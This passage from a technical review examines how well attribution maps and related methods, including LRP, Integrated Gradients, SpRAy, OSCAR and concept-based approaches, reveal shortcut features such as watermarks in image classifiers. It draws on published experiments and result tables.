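| | Integrated Gradients, LRP | 1 | −3.6 | −2.6 |

The classifier misclassifies the minority cat as "dog", and the map attributes the error to the corner pixel, which outweighs the core pixel by 3.6 to 1. Changing the corner pixel from −2 to 2 confirms this, as it raises the score by 7.2 and flips the prediction.

The result depends on the baseline. With the same classifier and image but a baseline of (0, −2), the minority cat's corner pixel equals its baseline value and gets a score of zero, so only the core pixel shows up on the map.

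### The horse classifier and the watermark

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known case of a map revealing a shortcut. The paper studies a linear classifier, not a neural network, for PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. A fixed formula described small patches of each picture, and the classifier received a summary of these descriptions as a long list of numbers called a Fisher vector.

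For some horse pictures, the LRP map was brightest away from the horse, in the lower left corner, which held a photographer's watermark. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that this was because the images came from the photo site Flickr and the horse pictures were often copyrighted. Researchers had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing the watermarks.

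Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited pictures to check whether the classifier relied on the watermark. The classifier no longer detected a horse in a horse picture once they removed the watermark, and it detected a horse in a picture of a sports car on a meadow once they added it.

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared this classifier with a neural network that they had fine-tuned from ImageNet weights. The two did almost equally well on horses, with average precision of 80.5% and 81.6%. The network's map highlighted the horse and rider, and removing the watermark left its prediction almost unchanged. They attribute this to the pre-training, since ImageNet includes zebras and sorrel horses. The network did use a different shortcut, the padding at the edges of aeroplane pictures, which they found only by clustering many maps.

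Neither classifier was a neural network trained from scratch. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports high relevance on the watermark for a VGG16 convolutional network trained on the same photographs, but it is unclear whether that network started from random weights.

In the horse case, the edits proved that the classifier relied on the watermark, which the map had only suggested. How far a map can be trusted without edits also depends on whether it would highlight a watermark that the classifier does not use as a shortcut. The fine-tuned network is a weak control for this because Lapuschkin and colleagues used different LRP rules for the two classifiers.

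### The same watermark in three training sets

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) ran that control on 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, using three versions of the collection. In the skewed version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark in the upper part of the picture. In the balanced version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it. The third version had no watermarks.

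They trained small networks with three convolutional layers, using five random initialisations for each of five data splits. They mention no pre-training, so these results, unlike most in this field, concern networks trained from scratch.

The next table gives AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dog gets a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

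| Training images | Skewed test | Balanced test | Test without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Without watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on skewed data had learned the shortcut, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the class. The AUROC of the networks trained on balanced data did not fall.

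Clark and colleagues then made maps for every test image, with and without the watermark, using five methods: Integrated Gradients, LRP-ε, LRP-αβ, Gradient SHAP (a randomised variant of Integrated Gradients) and Deconvolution (a backward calculation that passes on only positive signals). For comparison, they included two "maps" that don't use a classifier, the output of an edge-detection filter and the raw image.

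They measured the average importance of a watermark pixel divided by the average importance of any pixel in the image. A value of 1 means that the map does not single out the watermark. These are the averages for cats:

| Training images | Watermark in test image | Deconvolution | Integrated Gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed | yes | 1.38 | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
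| Balanced | yes | 1.36 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| Without watermarks | yes | 1.82 | 2.44 | 2.38 | 2.32 | 3.18 |
| Skewed | no | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.17 | 1.01 |

The edge filter scored 1.79 on the same watermarked cat images. Every method highlighted the watermark whether or not the watermark had predicted the class in training, and the highest values came from networks trained on images without it.

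Clark and colleagues also calculated R², the share of the variation in these scores that a factor explains. Across all three kinds of training, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation, depending on the method. Whether the training data were skewed or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. They conclude that the maps mainly reflect salience, or how much a structure stands out in the picture, rather than what the network learned.

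The 2% to 3% figure somewhat understates the effect of training because it includes maps of images without a watermark, which hardly differ between the two kinds of network. For watermarked cats alone, we can use the published averages and standard errors to estimate how often a random map from skewed training would have a higher watermark score than a random map from the other kind of network. This would happen about 55% of the time with Deconvolution and 75% with LRP-αβ, compared with 50% by chance. These scores are averages over five networks, so maps from single networks would probably be harder to tell apart.

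Clark and colleagues also used absolute values, which discard the sign of each score. Signed scores might separate the two kinds of network better, because the watermark should count towards "dog" in a network that has learned the shortcut, while balanced training data gives a network no basis for linking it to either class. Adding watermarks lowered the AUROC of the networks trained without them, so the watermark affected their output even though they could not have learned a link between it and the class. High scores from these networks are therefore not simply errors.

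A further experiment casts more doubt on the idea that maps show what a network has learned. Clark and colleagues stored the same pictures with reversed numbers, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black, and trained new networks. The pictures look the same to a person, and the AUROC figures were almost unchanged. Yet LRP-ε and Gradient SHAP now gave the watermarked area less importance when the light-coloured watermark was present than when it was absent. Integrated Gradients did the same for networks trained on skewed or balanced data. The methods' formulas may explain this. With a baseline of zero, for example, Integrated Gradients uses a pixel's value as a factor in its score, so pixels stored as small numbers tend to get small scores.

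The experiments used one type of network and the default settings of each method, so other combinations could do better.

### Maps of networks with random weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gave an earlier warning about attribution maps, which it calls saliency maps. Its first test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. By the last step, the network is back at random initialisation. If its map still looks like the original, the map can't show what the network learned in training.

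Their second test trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They ran the first test on an Inception v3 already trained on ImageNet, and both tests on small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They do not mention pre-training the small networks.

Input gradients and Grad-CAM changed clearly in both tests. Guided Backprop, which sets negative gradients to zero during backpropagation, hardly changed when the weights were randomised. With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but a person could still make out the bird in the map after several more blocks of layers had been randomised.

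Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradient by the image, so even if the gradient is pure noise, the map is a noisy copy of the picture and the bird remains visible. LRP behaves similarly. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), LRP maps for a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet still showed the bird after the weights in several blocks were randomised.

Convolution can also produce outlines without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one 3×3 filter, replaces negative outputs with zero (a ReLU) and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine neighbouring filter outputs are above zero. In a uniform area, that pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. The pattern changes at an edge, so edges appear on the map even if the filter is random.

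Later tests mostly agree, though their results depend on the measure used. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), randomising the last layer's weights was enough to bring the rank correlation between the original and new Integrated Gradients maps close to zero. Researchers still use the randomisation check, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Passing it shows that a map depends on the model's weights, but the map may still not help anyone find a shortcut.

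### Planted tags, stripes and blur

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested that directly with three planted shortcuts: a hospital tag, a stripe pattern and a blurred background. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, detecting arthritis in knee X-rays, and identifying dog breeds. The models were a small convolutional network and a ResNet-50, and the main text does not give their starting weights.

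A network counted as relying on a shortcut if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the shortcut's class when the shortcut was added to images the network had not assigned to that class. It counted as normal if fewer than 10% switched, for every class and all three shortcuts.

They then compared each map of a tagged image with an ideal map in which only the tag has any importance. The table gives the similarity, where 1 means identical. A useful method would score high for the networks that rely on the tag and low for the normal ones.

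| Task | Gradient, relies on tag | Gradient, normal | Integrated Gradients, relies on tag | Integrated Gradients, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breed | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. For dog breeds, the normal network's gradient maps were even closer to the ideal. With the blurred background, the methods worked poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

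An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may have only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' maps on such images and concluded that the maps gave no reliable warning. The maps did differ: their similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods, which is weak by the researchers' own scale. But an auditor with a single network can't make this comparison, and a map of an untagged image can't highlight the tag.

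They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, usually with an explanation, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend using it. The researchers warned one of the two groups about possible shortcuts. SmoothGrad, the only attribution map in the study, averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user names and illustrates with examples. A third method lists the most influential training images. The table gives the median ratings.

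| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Relies on shortcut, no warning | Normal, warned | Relies on shortcut, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, participants shown SmoothGrad rated the faulty classifier one point lower than the normal one, but still at the midpoint of the scale. A warning did not change the SmoothGrad group's ratings of either classifier. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty classifier, and TCAV works only if somebody has already named the feature to test.

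### Suppressor variables

A map can also highlight pixels that the network uses for a legitimate reason, although they do not predict the label. A suppressor variable is a feature that has no correlation with the label but helps the classifier remove noise from a feature that does. Suppose one pixel lies on the animal and another on the background, and the lighting d brightens both:

x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d,

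where y is +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and d is independent of y. The background pixel alone is useless for telling cats from dogs. But the classifier f = x₁ − x₂ subtracts the lighting and recovers y exactly.

For a dog image with d = 3, the pixels are 4 and 3, and both Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and LRP score them 4 and −3. A change in lighting changes both pixels together and leaves the prediction the same, so the classifier will also work in places with different lighting. An auditor who sees the large score on the background might therefore wrongly suspect a shortcut.

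A watermark can act as a suppressor when it covers some of the animal. A network trained on Clark and colleagues' balanced images may learn to detect the watermark and subtract it, and removing its reliance on the watermark could then make it less accurate. Suppression is unlikely to be the main cause of their results, though, because the networks trained without watermarks gave the watermark the highest scores, and they could not have learned to subtract it.

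### Features that share pixels

Unlike a watermark, which has its own place in the image, fur colour and animal shape occupy the same pixels. A bright area over a cat's body in an attribution map is therefore consistent with a classifier that uses either one.

Suppose an animal consists of two neighbouring pixels with brightness 0.8 and 0.2. One classifier uses colour, represented by the total brightness x₁ + x₂. The other uses shape, represented by the edge between the pixels, x₁ − x₂. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients and LRP give the pixels scores of 0.8 and 0.2 for the colour classifier, and 0.8 and −0.2 for the shape classifier. Many heat maps show only absolute values, which makes these two maps identical. Signed maps differ, but neither shows whether the classifier used colour or shape.

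Brightening both pixels by 0.1 distinguishes the classifiers, because it raises the colour score by 0.2 and leaves the shape score unchanged. Editing the image in this way tests the feature itself rather than its location.

Clark and colleagues studied a shared-pixel case with 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. In the skewed version, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. They stored each pixel as hue, lightness and saturation so that a map could score lightness separately, which is impossible with red, green and blue values. The networks, again trained from scratch, relied heavily on lightness, and their AUROC fell from 0.97 on skewed test images to 0.64 on balanced ones.

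The maps hardly reflected this. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness a slightly larger share in both darkened and brightened pictures, but only for the networks trained on skewed data, as one would want from a detector.

### Comparing maps with a reference network

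One way to test an attribution map is to compare the suspect network's map of an image with that of a reference network that doesn't use the shortcut. If both maps highlight a watermark equally, the highlighting reflects the image. If the suspect network's map highlights it more, the difference may reflect that network's training.

In the bone-age task, Integrated Gradients scored 0.67 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.46 for normal ones, a difference that might be large enough to use. For dog breeds, the scores were nearly the same, at 0.79 and 0.77. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, all five methods gave the watermark more importance after skewed training than after balanced training, so the average over many images contains some information even though a single map contains little.

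*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic than Adebayo and colleagues. Its subtitle suggests that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, and the paper proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation methods on that task.

Maps also differ between networks trained from scratch with different random starting weights, so the auditor needs several reference networks to learn how large these ordinary differences are. The references must also be trained on images without the skew. Someone who can balance the images for a particular feature already suspects that feature, and could measure accuracy on the minority groups instead.

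### Tracing a prediction back to training images

A map of the test image can't show a shortcut feature that is missing from the picture, even when its absence caused the error. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, therefore map the training images instead. They first measure how closely training image a is related to test image b,

G(a, b) = cos(∇ℓ(a), ∇ℓ(b)),

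where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. If G is positive, a small training step on a also lowers the loss on b. If it is negative, the step raises the loss on b. They then calculate the gradient of G with respect to the pixels of a, which shows the parts of the training image that matter most for this relation.

In the linear classifier, the corner pixel contributed −3.6 to the minority cat's score. The classifier's weights come from a single training step, so we can split this contribution by training images. The corner pixels of the majority images account for −3.8 and those of the minority images for +0.2. The error therefore comes from the corner pixels of the majority images.

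Bacha and George tested their method on a planted shortcut. They added a red square to the bottom right corner of training pictures of sheep, but not of cows, and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 from pre-trained weights. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such error, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, since the test picture contained no square. The most influential training images were sheep with the square, and the new maps highlighted the square.

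Bacha and George repeated the test with a small convolutional network trained from scratch on photographs of dogs, ships and automobiles. They varied the share of dog pictures with a coloured patch from 0% to 100% in 17 steps. As the share rose, the network increasingly classified ships with the patch as dogs. For five of these ships at each step, they took the ten training images that most increased the loss and checked where the top 10% of the map's pixels lay. The proportion inside the patch grew as the share rose.

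That growth may have a simpler cause. As more dog pictures have the patch, more of the ten selected images are likely to contain it, and a coloured square stands out in any picture. The experiment does not include a version of Clark and colleagues' balanced set, in which the patch would appear equally often in every class.

In another experiment, Bacha and George tested the maps on ordinary photographs without a conspicuous patch, using a small network of the same kind. They kept only the 20% of a training image's pixels that the map ranked highest, replaced the rest with the average colour, and trained the network for one more step on the result. The loss on the related test image fell by 0.08 on average, whereas it rose by 0.08 when they kept a random 20% of the pixels instead. The maps therefore identified pixels that affect what the network learns, but this test did not involve a shortcut.

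## Finding an unknown shortcut across many images

An auditor who looks at attribution maps one at a time can miss a shortcut, because a map can only highlight what is in its image. About a fifth of the PASCAL horse photographs had the watermark, so a random sample of ten would include no watermarked photographs about 11% of the time. If a cue appears in 2% of the images, the auditor needs to look at 149 maps for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

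Pooling maps over a whole dataset solves this coverage problem but not the salience problem, because a conspicuous watermark can stand out across many maps even if the classifier doesn't rely on it. The methods below therefore produce candidates for testing, and they differ mainly in how much the auditor needs to know beforehand.

### Sorting maps into clusters

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) in 2019, in the same paper that described the horse classifier. SpRAy needs a trained network and a set of images, usually from one class, but no labels for the shortcut. It has five steps.

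1. Compute a relevance map hᵢ for each image, for example with LRP, and shrink it to a lower resolution.

2. Build a graph in which every map is a point. Link each map to its nearest neighbours with a similarity of

   sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

   and set all other similarities to zero. The number σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance.

3. Put the similarities into a matrix S, put the row sums of S on the diagonal of a matrix D, and compute the graph Laplacian L = I − D⁻¹S. Take the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every map, so ten eigenvectors describe each map by ten numbers.

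4. Cluster these short descriptions with a standard algorithm such as k-means, or plot them in two dimensions with t-SNE or UMAP, two programs that try to keep similar points close together.

5. Look at the images and maps in each cluster and decide what the network seems to be using.

An example with four maps shows why the eigenvectors help. Suppose maps 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.9, maps 3 and 4 also have 0.9, and every other pair has 0.1 (leaving out each map's similarity to itself). The smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector (1, 1, 1, 1) gives every map the same value, so it can't separate them. The next is 0.36, and its eigenvector (1, 1, −1, −1) separates the two similar pairs. The other two eigenvalues are both 1.82, and their eigenvectors separate maps within those pairs.

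Delzer and Bender illustrate the result with handwritten digits. Half of the zeros in their dataset are red, while the other zeros and all other digits are white. A network can recognise a red zero by its colour but has to recognise a white one by its shape. When they ran SpRAy on the zeros, the maps formed two distinct clusters, one for each colour, which they interpret as two decision strategies. They do not give the starting weights for this illustration. It also lacks a control. Because red and white zeros are different pictures, their maps might form two clusters even for a network that ignores colour.

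An auditor can also run the same steps on relevance scores from a deeper layer instead of the pixels. Features that share pixels, such as fur colour and shape, may occupy different channels in that layer. People cannot read these scores as heat maps, but they can still inspect the pictures in each cluster.

### How well SpRAy recovers known groups

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on ResNet-18s that they had trained from random initialisation, which makes this one of the few detection studies that bear directly on training from scratch. They used five tasks:

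- telling dark from bright small squares, with background brightness as the shortcut
- recognising smiles in CelebA, with the opacity of an added watermark as the shortcut
- recognising blond hair in CelebA, with gender as the shortcut
- detecting tumours in tissue images from Camelyon17, with the colour cast of two hospitals as the shortcut
- judging the maturity of ovarian follicles, with follicle size as the shortcut

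For every task except the last, they drew 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the symmetric version, the shortcut agreed with the label in 98% of each class, which left ten minority images per class. In the asymmetric version, only one class was skewed, so there was one minority group of ten. The table shows how many images they assigned to each minority group with SpRAy, and how many of those belonged there.

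| Task | Version | Minority group | True size | Assigned | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | symmetric | first class | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| | symmetric | second class | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| | asymmetric | second class | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling | symmetric | not smiling | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| | symmetric | smiling | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| | asymmetric | smiling | 10 | no usable clusters | |
| Tumours | symmetric | healthy | 10 | no usable clusters | |
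| | symmetric | tumour | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| | asymmetric | tumour | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Blond hair | both | all | 10 each | no usable clusters | |

The follicle images kept their natural skew and had larger minority groups, but only 76% and 63% of the images assigned to those groups belonged there.

SpRAy worked reliably only for the squares, where the shortcut is a simple difference in brightness. Small groups cannot fully explain the failures, because the squares also had minority groups of ten. Delzer and Bender suggest that ten faces or tissue samples vary too much for their maps to form a distinct pattern. The watermark result surprised them because a watermark was the main example in the original demonstration of SpRAy. In their version, however, every portrait had a watermark, and only its opacity varied.

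SpRAy failed even though the networks had learned a shortcut. On balanced test images, the network for the asymmetric smiling task correctly classified only 1% of the images in its worst group, so it relied almost entirely on the watermark, yet its maps gave no usable clusters. An auditor therefore cannot conclude that a network is free of shortcuts because SpRAy finds no clear clusters.

Some of the failures may have revealed a second, accidental shortcut. In the tissue task, a few healthy images and no tumour images had a black bar across them, and the maps clustered by the bar instead of the colour cast. In the blond-hair task, the portraits often clustered by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender had no labels for the bar or the background colour and did not test whether the networks relied on them, so the clusters may simply reflect how different the pictures look.

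The successes took a lot of human work. Four automatic clustering algorithms almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew the cluster boundaries by hand on t-SNE and UMAP plots. UMAP tended to split the majority group into several pieces, which could mislead someone who does not know how many strategies to expect. An intermediate layer worked best for background brightness, and one of the last layers worked best for most other shortcuts. How clear the heat maps looked did not reliably indicate how well they would cluster. Delzer and Bender knew which shortcut they were looking for and could check each attempt against the true labels. They doubt that someone without this knowledge would get the same results.

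### Choosing a network with two minority images

Having few minority images causes a second problem when an auditor uses them to choose between networks, such as those produced by several attempts to remove a shortcut. In the four resampled tasks, the validation sets had only two images in each minority group. Delzer and Bender chose networks by average group accuracy, the unweighted mean of the four groups' accuracies. Misclassifying one minority image lowers this average by 12.5 percentage points, while misclassifying one majority image in the symmetric version lowers it by about a quarter of a point.

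Suppose a minority group has only two validation images, and a network's true accuracy on that group is 40%. The network will get both images right, and so appear perfect on the group, 16% of the time. If an engineer tries 20 such networks and their results are independent, the chance that at least one appears perfect is 97%. Real attempts share the same two images, so their results are not independent, but a long search still favours lucky networks. A good network can also lose by bad luck, since one with a true accuracy of 90% will miss at least one of the two images 19% of the time.

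This happened when Delzer and Bender compared the layers at which they could apply one correction method on the asymmetric blond-hair task. Validation accuracy was highest at layer 1 and test accuracy at layer 6. It also happened on the symmetric smiling task, where the network they selected using SpRAy's labels had an average group accuracy of 57.0% on test images, compared with 68.7% for the one selected using true labels. Another of their 20 top candidates would have done about as well as the latter, but the mislabelled validation images kept them from identifying it.

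### Comparing three networks region by region

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, December 2025) proposes OSCAR, a method that replaces the visual inspection of clusters with a correlation. The auditor has to name the suspected attribute and have labels for it. OSCAR can therefore show where an attribute such as gender affects a classifier, but the auditor can't use it to find an attribute they don't already suspect.

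The method uses three networks: the classifier under audit, a reference network trained on the same task with images balanced for the attribute, and a network trained to predict the attribute. For each network, the auditor makes an attribution map of every test image, divides the map into regions, averages the scores within each region and ranks the regions by importance. The median rank of each region over all test images gives one ranking per network.

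If the audited classifier uses gender, its ranking should resemble that of the gender network. But both may rank the middle of the picture highly simply because the face is there, so OSCAR removes whatever the reference network can explain. With T for the audited classifier, A for the attribute network and R for the reference, the partial correlation is

ρ = (r_TA − r_TR·r_AR) / √((1 − r_TR²)(1 − r_AR²)),

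where each r is the ordinary correlation between two rankings. Suppose T and A each correlate with R at 0.8. If they correlate with each other at 0.64, ρ is zero, because the reference accounts for the whole resemblance. If they correlate at 0.9, ρ is 0.72. This builds in the reference network that single maps lack, and it should cancel much of the effect of salience.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on blond hair and gender in CelebA, on fluid around the lungs and sex in chest X-rays, and on Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. All their networks started from ImageNet weights. The skewed training sets for the first two tasks had 10,000 images, with only 25 in each minority group. For a ResNet-50, the partial correlation was 0.96 to 0.97 on CelebA and 0.90 to 0.92 on the X-rays. It was somewhat lower for a second architecture. On the brain scans, it was 0.89.

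High partial correlations alone would prove little, so it is more useful to test whether they fall when the shortcut weakens. As the researchers raised the minority share of the training images from 0.5% to 40%, worst-group accuracy rose and the partial correlation fell, to around zero for the X-rays and below zero for CelebA. A probe for gender hardly changed, with an AUROC on CelebA of 0.98 for the most skewed ResNet-50 and 0.97 for the balanced one. The partial correlation therefore tracked how much the model relied on the shortcut, while the probe measured only whether the model encoded gender.

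OSCAR also produces a map of how much each region contributes to the correlation. To check these maps, Achara and colleagues reduced the network's features in regions linked to gender and amplified those in regions linked to the task. Worst-group accuracy of the ResNet-50 on CelebA rose from 20.8% to 74.8%, but averaged only 21.1% when the regions in the maps were shuffled. On chest X-rays, where sex affects much of the image, it rose only from 25.9% to 30.3%. The regions identified on CelebA therefore affected the predictions, although the researchers needed labelled test images to choose how strongly to adjust the features.

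The p-values are less reliable than the correlations. OSCAR tests significance by shuffling the regions as if they were independent. With a ResNet-50, the software spreads the 49 values of Grad-CAM's 7×7 grid over more than 49 regions. Neighbouring regions therefore have similar scores whatever the network has learned, which makes a chance correlation look more significant than it is.

### Shortcuts that change place

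Taking the median over all images assumes that a region shows roughly the same thing in each one. This is reasonable for cropped faces and aligned brain scans. But if a hospital tag appeared in a random corner of each X-ray, each corner would contain it in only about a quarter of the images, and the corner's median rank would depend mostly on the images where it had no tag.

Achara, Manickam and colleagues drop this step in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (August 2026). They calculate the partial correlation separately for each image, which gives each image its own map of shortcut regions. Swapping the roles of the reference and attribute networks gives a second map, of task regions. They join the two maps and sort the images into eight groups, using either k-means, which puts each image in one group, or non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which describes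 each image as a mixture of several patterns. The auditor gets an average map and typical images for each group. In one CelebA group, nine of the ten most typical portraits showed men, eight showed blond people, and the classifier got nine wrong.

To measure whether the groups help an auditor, the researchers calculated each group's error rate on half of a balanced test set and used it to rank the images in the other half by risk. The table shows, for NMF, the share of all errors that fell in the riskiest 20% of images. Checking a random 20% of images would find 20% of the errors on average.

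| Dataset | Attribute | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | gender | 63.5% | 59.3% |
| Chest X-rays | sex | 57.1% | 40.2% |
| Waterbirds | background | 48.1% | 73.8% |
| Camelyon17 | medical centre | 43.4% | 46.2% |
| Skin lesions | image source | 40.2% | 31.5% |

Random checking is a weak baseline for a method that already requires attribute labels. Half the images in a balanced test set belong to minority groups. If all the errors were in these groups, an auditor could find 40% of them by checking a fifth of the test set, picked at random from those groups alone. The method's results for skin lesions are no better than that.

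The selected images also varied between training runs. Two independently trained sets of networks shared 26% to 53% of their riskiest images, compared with 20% expected by chance. These networks all started from ImageNet weights, and networks trained from scratch may agree less.

A masking test gave mixed support for the maps. Covering the task regions usually reduced accuracy sharply, by 26.5 points for the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. Covering the shortcut regions should have narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups if those regions contained the shortcut, but with the group-level maps it did so in only three of the ten combinations of dataset and network. Changing the features inside the network narrowed the gap in all ten, by up to 12.8 points, but this method amplified the task regions as well as suppressing the shortcut regions.

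A region can score highly either because both networks rank it as more important than the reference predicts or because both rank it as less important. In the second case, the map may highlight a region that neither network uses. The maps are also still fixed grids, and Achara and colleagues note that poor alignment between images can affect the groups, especially in Waterbirds, tissue and skin images.

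### Directions that stand for a named feature

An image region does not show whether a classifier relies on fur colour or shape when both lie on the same animal. Other methods therefore search the network's activations for a direction that corresponds to a feature, wherever it appears in the image.

A concept activation vector (CAV) is such a direction for a feature that a person has named. The auditor supplies images with and without the feature, preferably all from one class, since the direction would otherwise also pick up differences between the classes. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets from their activations at one layer, and its weights form the vector v. The network's sensitivity to the feature on one image is then

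S = ∇ₐf(a) · v,

where a is the image's activations and f the class score. A positive value means that a small step in the direction of the feature raises the score.

Suppressor variables can make the classifier's weights point in the wrong direction. If two activations behave like the two pixels in the earlier lighting example, the weights point along (1, −1) to cancel the lighting, but changing the feature moves the activations along (1, 0). Pahde and colleagues therefore proposed using the covariance between the activations and the feature, divided by the feature's variance. For a feature that is either present or absent, this is the average activation with the feature minus the average without it, which is (1, 0) in the example. Delzer and Bender found that this version usually worked better.

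They did not score the directions but used them to remove shortcuts, which works only if the directions are roughly right. In their symmetric tasks, with randomly initialised networks and true group labels, removing the direction and fine-tuning the later layers raised average group accuracy from 51.1% to 78.6% for the squares. For blond hair, with gender as the shortcut, it rose only from 72.7% to 74.4%. Gender involves many facial features, and eight minority images per class may be too few to find a direction for it, even if a single direction exists.

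### Components that a person reviews

A CAV cannot reveal a feature that nobody has named. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, instead split each class score into components and asked people to say what each one showed. They start with the last layer, where the score for a class is a sum of activations times weights. For the training images of that class, they list these products and run a principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the lists vary most. If ψ(x) is the list for image x, ψ̄ the average list and vₗ the l-th direction, then

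score(x) = constant + Σₗ αₗ(x), with αₗ(x) = ⟨ψ(x) − ψ̄, vₗ⟩ · (sum of the entries of vₗ).

Each component thus has a definite share of the score. A reviewer looks at the training images where a component's share is largest and judges whether the images have the object or something else in common. For the class "hummingbird", one component responded to bird feeders, and for "freight car", one responded to graffiti.

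Neuhaus and colleagues then checked their findings on pictures that contain the suspected shortcut but not the object, such as a feeder without a bird. If the classifier still predicts "hummingbird", the feeder alone is enough to produce that prediction. They published these pictures as Spurious ImageNet, a dataset that can be used to test any ImageNet classifier. The check confirms individual shortcuts, but nobody knows how many the reviewers missed, because no complete list of ImageNet's shortcuts exists. The network they searched was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to resist small adversarial changes. ImageNet was the target task, not pretraining for another task, but such networks often start from an ordinary ImageNet model, so this is not clear evidence about training from random initialisation.

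### Asking which concept would correct an error

Because reviewing every component takes time, *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) ranks the candidates automatically, using a trained network and a set of images with ordinary class labels. For each class, the method cuts patches from the images that the network assigns to that class and records their activations in a late layer. NMF then expresses these activations as sums of a few non-negative vectors, called concepts. The paper used ten concepts per class on photographs.

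The ranking uses the network's errors. For a misclassified image with activations a, they leave the weights alone and move the activations one step in the direction that lowers the loss:

a′ = a − d·∇ₐL,

where d is the step size. They then compare which concepts are active before and after the step. In the cat-and-dog task, a light cat that the network calls "dog" already has the shape of a cat, so the step should mainly add the concept "dark fur". A dark dog that the network calls "cat" should lose it.

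A concept's score is the average of two numbers: the net share of missed cats in which the step switches the concept on, and the net share of false cats in which it switches the concept off. If "dark fur" is active in 10% of the missed cats before the step and 80% after it, the first number is 0.7. If it is active in 90% of the false cats before the step and 30% after it, the second is 0.6, and the score is 0.65. Vitry and colleagues flag concepts that score above 0.55, a threshold they chose by comparing scores with known shortcuts.

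On Waterbirds, with a pre-trained ResNet-18, about four concepts were flagged per network. The patches for landbirds typically showed bamboo and other plants, and those for waterbirds showed waves and open sea. The activity of the flagged concepts had an average correlation of 0.39 with the true background, compared with 0.15 for other concepts. On CelebA, with a pre-trained ResNet-50, the flagged concepts correlated with gender only slightly more than the others did, at 0.16 on average compared with 0.12. One of them seemed to respond to hair length and shape.

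Suppressing the flagged concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA. Suppressing the same number of randomly chosen concepts changed that accuracy by about two points on average. The CelebA concepts therefore affected the errors even though they matched gender poorly, similar to the earlier experiment where hair length was a proxy for sex. A person still has to look at the patches and decide what each concept means and whether it is a legitimate reason for the answer.

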